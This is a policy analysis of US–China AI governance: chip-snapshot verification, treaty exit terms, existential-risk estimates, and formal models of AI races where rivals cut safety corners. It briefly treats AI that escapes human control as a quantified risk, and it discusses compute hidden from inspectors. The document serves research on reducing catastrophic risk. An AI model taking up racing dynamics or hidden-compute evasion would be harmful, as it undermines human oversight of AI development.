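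Aschenbrenner is therefore right that a longer lead allows more care, and those who want better relations are right that less enmity does too. But the same policy can change both. If chip controls doubled both the American lead and the enmity, the safe level of care would stay the same. The model also assumes that each team knows how far ahead it is, that there is a single winner and that the leader uses its lead to improve safety. The last assumption looks doubtful for 2026, when Trump rejected calls to slow down while the United States was ahead.

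Some supporters of a US lead in AI see no conflict between keeping that lead and cooperating with China. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants both tighter chip controls to maximize the lead and narrow talks on AI safety that are kept separate from the controls. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that export controls should stay off the agenda, but they oppose McGuire's idea of using the talks to seek limits on either country's AI.

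### Agreements that could outlast a withdrawal

Inspections under New START stopped years before the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons expired. An AI agreement between similar rivals would probably face a walkout or suspension at some point, so its designers need to plan for one.

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid this problem by not relying on an agreement that either side could withdraw from. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which specialists from both countries compare tests and safeguards, and each government then does what it would want to do anyway. If one side stops taking part, the other has no reason to drop its precautions. Their model is the Lima statement. However, parallel action cannot deliver steps that are worth taking only if the other side takes them too, such as slowing down AI development.

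Trade restrictions could discourage countries from leaving an international AI agreement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that would certify whether each country's AI rules meet a common standard. Members would refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries or to sell them essential inputs such as chips. A government that withdrew would lose markets as well as goodwill. This could work well as a deterrent for a middle-sized economy, but it would have less effect on China, which is building its own chips, or the United States, which already dominates much of the supply.

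Stricter limits would need verification. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests having AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors would sample chips and check that their snapshots match the training records the owner declared. If a secret project used 1% of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This check would miss chips the country never declared, so somebody would have to track chips from the factory.

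The exit terms of AI agreements deserve more thought than those of nuclear treaties received. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. At the rate Kwa and colleagues measured, the length of tasks AI can handle nearly doubles in that time.

An agreement could also create a danger when it ends. Suppose it capped the size of training runs for five years while each country's stock of chips doubled every year. When it lapsed, each side would have 32 times as much computing power as at the start and a strong incentive to use it before the other did. Limiting chip stocks as well would reduce this jump, as would raising the cap in steps, with inspections continuing for some time after the last step. But a staged exit depends on both governments staying calm enough to follow it, and governments usually leave treaties when tensions are high.

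More modest continuity may be possible sooner. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. If career officials at an agency like CAISI had run the Geneva channel, it might have survived the 2024 election.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Proposals for controlling AI often borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency or from arms control treaties. Asia Society accepts the comparison on one point, that governments were also late to build institutions in the early nuclear age. But private companies develop AI and improve it through constant updates, and AI may never have an equivalent of the first atomic test to focus American and Chinese attention.

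The materials used in nuclear weapons and AI differ even more. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but anyone with a copy of a trained model can make another at almost no cost. Most Chinese models are open, so anyone may download them, and no treaty could recall the copies. Distillation also lets a competitor reproduce some of a model's abilities without having a copy of it. In this respect, AI models are more like the microbes covered by the Biological Weapons Convention than plutonium.

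Critics can overstate the weaknesses of the nuclear comparison. The most capable models still need very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which can be counted. The comparison therefore fits the training of large models better than their later use or copying. Practice has also moved somewhat toward the nuclear approach. Since April 2024, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a bomb. Asia Society thinks this risk might be easier to discuss with China than cyberattacks, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread.

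### Two readings of 2026

On one reading, rivalry delayed cooperation that both countries needed. The governments had a working channel in May 2024 and let it lapse for 28 months. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart it, but no one met for another four months. In that time, American officials floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned Claude from internal use. The agreements that followed have no thresholds, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump was still speaking against global rules on AI at Shenzhen.

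On the other hand, fear of a shared danger restarted the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point. About five weeks later, the presidents agreed to talks, and *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* attributes the preparations to alarm in both capitals. The administration had shown no interest in the dialogue in early 2025, but by September 2026 it was proposing an alert system. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline through a similar sequence.

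The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because fear is a good explanation for the timing of the talks, and rivalry for how little the governments have agreed. Rivalry is a weaker explanation for the original gap, which resulted at least as much from a change of president and a thinly staffed channel. Trump's team was also uninterested in AI safety at home, so it might have neglected the talks even if China had been friendlier.

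US–China relations also thawed in 2026. Trump and Xi had planned four meetings for the year, were cutting tariffs and wanted results to announce. Chinese officials saw the AI talks as a major outcome of the September summit. Mythos might have led to more export controls and no dialogue if relations had not improved, though the summits might have dealt only with soybeans and tariffs without it. If the thaw was a large part of why the dialogue began, the next quarrel over Taiwan or chips could disrupt it, because it is still part of the trade talks and depends on the officials who run them.

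## How the interruption of governance compares with direct technical risks

Rivalry limited what the United States and China agreed about AI, but it is hard to say how much more dangerous the technology became as a result. A few researchers have estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from individual technologies and from great-power war. Their estimates are informed guesses, and the two most detailed ones for war leave out the effects of conflict on governance.

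### The published estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. On episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he gave a 50% chance that people would create AI more intelligent than humanity this century and an 80% chance that they would stay in charge of the future if they did, which leaves a 10% chance of losing control.

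For war, he estimated that about a tenth of the total risk would disappear if great powers were certain not to fight each other, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. The figure therefore combines damage to governance with the effects of arms races and the destruction that a war would cause.

| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Chance | Includes lost cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
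| Ord, 2020 | All existential risks | 100 years | 1 in 6 | Yes |
| Ord, 2020 | AI that escapes human control | 100 years | 1 in 10 | Not separately |
| Ord, 2020 | Engineered pandemics | 100 years | 1 in 30 | Not separately |
| Ord, 2020 | Nuclear war | 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | Not separately |
| Ord, 2020 | Great-power war, as a risk factor | 100 years | About 1 in 60 | Yes |
| Clare, 2022 | Great-power war | To 2100 | 1–2% | No |
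| Clare, for 80,000 Hours | Lasting damage from a war itself | This century | 0.05–2% | No |

In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022), multiplied the chances of each step towards a catastrophe. He thought there was about a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100. Over 99% of the risk in his model came from weapons that nobody has invented yet, which he thought were more likely than not to appear. If a great-power war broke out, he gave a 30–70% chance that someone would use them, and a 0.5–25% chance that their use would cause an existential catastrophe. If the chances of these three steps are set at 60%, 50% and 10%, the total risk is 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 1%.

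Clare's later range comes from 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, which uses forecasts from 2023. At the low end, he assumed that conventional war and four kinds of weapon each contribute about 0.005% to the risk of extinction, for a total of 0.025%. At the high end, he considered a statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in which any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction. Fifty wars in a century would then carry a risk of about 1.5%. Clare thought this too high, because the model extrapolates to wars more than 100 times larger than the Second World War. He settled on 0.025–1% for extinction and roughly doubled it to allow for other kinds of lasting damage.

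Neither of Clare's figures covers the interruption of governance. In 2022 he described how tension could make it harder for countries to cooperate against other dangers, but he left this effect out of the model because he was too uncertain about it. The later range counts only catastrophes that a war causes directly. Neither omission implies an estimate of zero.

Clare remarked that his estimate of 1–2% was close to Ord's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Ord's figure includes the effects of lost cooperation and Clare's does not. Estimates for single technologies are no more certain. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons over the next century at about 0.01%, a tenth of Ord's estimate. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, also give much lower chances of catastrophe than specialists do. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting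 Research Institute discusses this gap in 80,000 Hours' *#200*.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reviewed his risk estimates without giving new numbers. He thought the risk had fallen for climate change and risen for nuclear weapons, and he saw no clear direction of change for pandemics or AI. He gave three reasons for the rise in nuclear risk: the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of New START, and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the field's funding. The last two are losses of governance, but Ord did not say how much they added to the risk, and MacArthur had decided to leave before the invasion of Ukraine.

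### A formula for the missing part

The missing part depends on three quantities. Let *q* be the chance of severe great-power conflict over some period, *r* the technical risk in that period if there is no such conflict, and *m* the factor by which conflict multiplies that risk. The risk is *r* with probability 1 − *q*, and *m* × *r* with probability *q*. Averaging the two gives *r* plus an extra amount:

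*Added risk = q × (m − 1) × r*

As a purely illustrative example, if *q* is 0.3, *r* is 5% and *m* is 1.3, conflict adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 5%, or 0.45 percentage points, to the risk. If conflict instead leads governments to build better defences and institutions, *m* could be below 1. With *m* at 0.9, conflict would reduce the risk by 0.15 percentage points.

On the first set of figures, the technology's direct risk would be about eleven times the risk added by conflict. The two would be equal if *m* were about 4.3. But the added risk of 0.45 points is well within Clare's range for the damage from war itself, so leaving it out could seriously understate the harm that great-power conflict does.

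Nobody has measured *m*, but Ord's estimate implies a rough value. If great-power war accounts for a tenth of all existential risk and *q* is 0.3, *m* is about 1.4. The value for the interruption of governance alone would be lower, because Ord's estimate also includes the destruction from war.

The formula needs some care in use:

- Published estimates describe the world as it is, rivalries included. Using Ord's 10% for AI as *r* would count part of the effect of conflict twice.
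- The added risk is proportional to the danger of the technology. With the same *q* and *m*, a technology with a peacetime risk of 0.1% adds only 0.009 points.
- The three quantities can affect each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race for advanced AI could itself make war more likely. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win, or one might strike because it feared being overtaken.

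Forecasters could estimate *m* by judging the same technical risk twice, once assuming severe conflict and once assuming none. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes interviews with 24 people, mostly specialists in AI and existential risk, to find the questions most informative about AI risk. A similar exercise about conflict would give at least a range of expert opinion.

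### The race model

Conflict could increase technical risk even if every institution kept working, because fear of a rival gives developers a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect. The limit *s = d / e* comes from one version of the model, in which there are two teams and each knows the other's strength.

In the general model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. A team's score is its capability minus its care, *s*, and the highest score wins. Care, enmity (*e*) and the value of each outcome work as they do in the two-team case. When *μ* is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

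Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its care by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* × *s*, so the team gains *εes*/*μ*. However, it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and its own AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

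*s = μ / (e × n)* (up to a maximum of 1)

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and *μ* | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
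| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

These percentages are useful for comparison, not as forecasts. Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and so does having little to gain from cutting corners. More teams usually make it more dangerous. Doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the risk by 1.2 if the teams know only their own capability and by 1.6 if they know everyone's, so *m* has no single value even in a model this simple.

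The most surprising result is in the last row, where the risk doubles when each team learns how strong the other is, because teams that discover they are close in strength behave recklessly. This would be a problem for verification, since inspectors tell each side how far the other has progressed.

### Models that qualify it

The result about information depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the better-performing state is more likely to win but not certain to. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, and the race is safer if states know each other's capabilities than if they keep them secret. Full knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when small leads strongly affect who wins. In the paper's main example, which assumes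 strong enmity, knowledge becomes more dangerous at roughly the point where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

Researchers use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials could not check this, believed they were far behind, and rushed to catch up. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case suggests that inspections could have calmed the race, but the researchers chose it to illustrate their model, not to test it.

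A larger lead may not always help either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race over time in which states can wait until they have learned how to make a technology safer. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In a bitter rivalry, the country that has fallen behind may take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, reports a similar effect.

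The original model also gives each team only one decision. Two newer models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let competitors watch and respond to each other. In the first, from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance a dangerous technology until they choose to stop for good. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, they will only go so far, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster.

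In a version of the model where both firms would benefit from stopping together, each may still suspect that the other will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

This is a more direct argument for maintaining governance during a conflict. Inspections and regular contact provide the quick detection and some of the trust that restraint requires, and a conflict can remove both. However, the model is about profit-seeking firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that it may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

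In the second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, but once the danger is high enough, only a slower pace is stable, because neither firm wants to lose its future profits in a disaster. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while before releasing them.

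*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, so it cancels out of the decision whether to wait, and even an enormous danger deters nobody. The disagreement depends on whether one side's restraint makes a disaster less likely. It does if the rival slows down in response, but if the rival presses ahead regardless, holding back only means losing the race. Governments that can check what a rival is doing have more reason to expect it to slow down in response.

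### When an interruption does serious harm

Losing governance adds much risk only if four conditions hold: the governance is effective, the conflict stops it, the gap covers the period when the technology is dangerous, and nothing replaces it. Suppose that effective governance halves a technology's risk, so that losing it doubles the risk, and that each of the other three conditions holds in two out of three conflicts. All three would then hold in about 30% of conflicts (0.67³), which makes *m* about 1.3.

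This calculation treats the conditions as independent, but they probably aren't. A war long enough to cover the dangerous period would also make it harder for anyone to provide a substitute, so all the conditions may be met at once more often than the multiplication implies.

Interrupting governance does little harm if the governance was not working. The Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet programme while it was in force, and the Geneva talks on AI had produced no rules before they lapsed. Governance can even backfire. Wiblin and colleagues include an example from Ord's book, in which an earlier treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan's programme in the Second World War, on the reasoning that weapons Western powers wanted to ban must be worth having. The loss of New START's warhead inspections is a better example of an interruption to worry about.

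Conflict is often only one of the reasons why work stops, and sometimes work continues despite it. The pandemic halted the New START inspections, and a dispute over who would control the National Science Foundation delayed its creation. Smallpox eradication continued through the Vietnam War, and IAEA staff have stayed at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Conflict most clearly ended useful work when inspectors lost access to Iran's bombed sites and when the League of Nations' epidemic bureau in Singapore closed.

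The timing of a gap matters more for some technologies than for others. The telegraph union could go years without a full conference because delaying new rules was not dangerous. Plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, so a few years without inspections are a tiny fraction of that time, but a single theft in those years could be enough to cause serious harm. With AI, the most dangerous period might be short. If so, a break like the 28 months without official US–China talks could cover most of it.

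Replacements have often limited the damage from interrupted governance. The League's economists continued their work at Princeton, and other agencies took over most of the American wartime research office's work. Satellites partly replace the missing inspectors in Russia, but they are a much poorer substitute at the Isfahan tunnels. Iran is therefore the strongest case for a large indirect effect. But the risk there is that one more country builds a bomb, which is far short of existential catastrophe.

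### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Rivalry can also make the world safer. Clare points out that governments are likely to invest in defensive technology when tensions are high, which may help against accidents as well as attacks. He also suggests that a divided world might avoid making the same mistake everywhere at once. For example, COVID-19 could have been worse if every country had copied American policy. Cold War competition helped create the IAEA and led the Soviet Union to supply vaccine for the smallpox campaign. So *m* could be below 1 for some technologies.

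Diversity among countries is more useful against some dangers than others. If one country handles a pandemic badly, others can still protect many of their own people, but their caution may not save them if one country releases an AI that nobody can control.

Technical failures also happen in peacetime, even when regulators are doing their jobs. Wiblin and colleagues retell another of Ord's examples, from 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British laboratory through a badly maintained pipe. The authorities renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, and two weeks later the virus leaked again. Accidents like this are a good reason to put direct technical risk first, but conflict could still add to that risk. If conflict multiplies the risk, it adds more when the peacetime risk is already high.

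### Which problem to work on

Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours favours work on specific risks over work on great-power conflict. Reducing great-power tension could lower five risks at once, from conventional war, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. But he guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk by the same amount. So he thinks most people should work on conflict only if they would be two or three times more effective there. He calls this a very rough calculation and says he could easily be wrong.

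Part of his reasoning is that many people already try to prevent war. He estimates that about 13,000 people, mostly in the US government, work on the most serious great-power issues, compared with an earlier estimate of 400 working on existential risks from AI. Scholars also disagree about what prevents war. Nuclear deterrence, for example, may make great-power wars less likely but far worse if they happen.

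The formula supports Clare's conclusion even if conflict is no harder to reduce than technical risk. With the earlier figures, cutting *r* by a tenth lowers the total risk by about 0.55 percentage points, compared with about 0.05 for cutting *q* by a tenth. Making war less likely also reduces the risk from its destruction, by at most another 0.2 points on Clare's figures. A higher *m* would not make cutting *q* more effective than cutting *r*, because making a technology safer also reduces the risk that conflict would multiply.

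The best counterargument is that some safety measures require rivals to cooperate. Laboratories can improve their own safety work during a cold war, but a verified limit on AI training requires both governments to take part. If most of the available reduction in *r* depends on such agreements, relations may have to improve first.

Ord thought that people worried about existential risk undervalued work on reducing great-power conflict. He said they admire someone who works on asteroids but may not see a person trying to ease US–China tensions as one of their own, even though the asteroid risk is far smaller. He also called the idea of a risk factor dangerous, because almost anything worthwhile can count as indirectly reducing some risk, and people might use this to justify whatever they already wanted to do.

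Another, more targeted option is to make governance less likely to fail when conflict comes. Lowering *m* from 1.3 to 1.2 in the illustrative case would remove 0.15 points of risk, about as much as cutting *r* by 3%. The gain is modest, but it doesn't require preventing a war or solving a technical problem. Some measures look cheap, such as an office in a neutral country or emergency contacts who stay in post when a government changes. Nobody seems to have estimated how far they would lower *m*.
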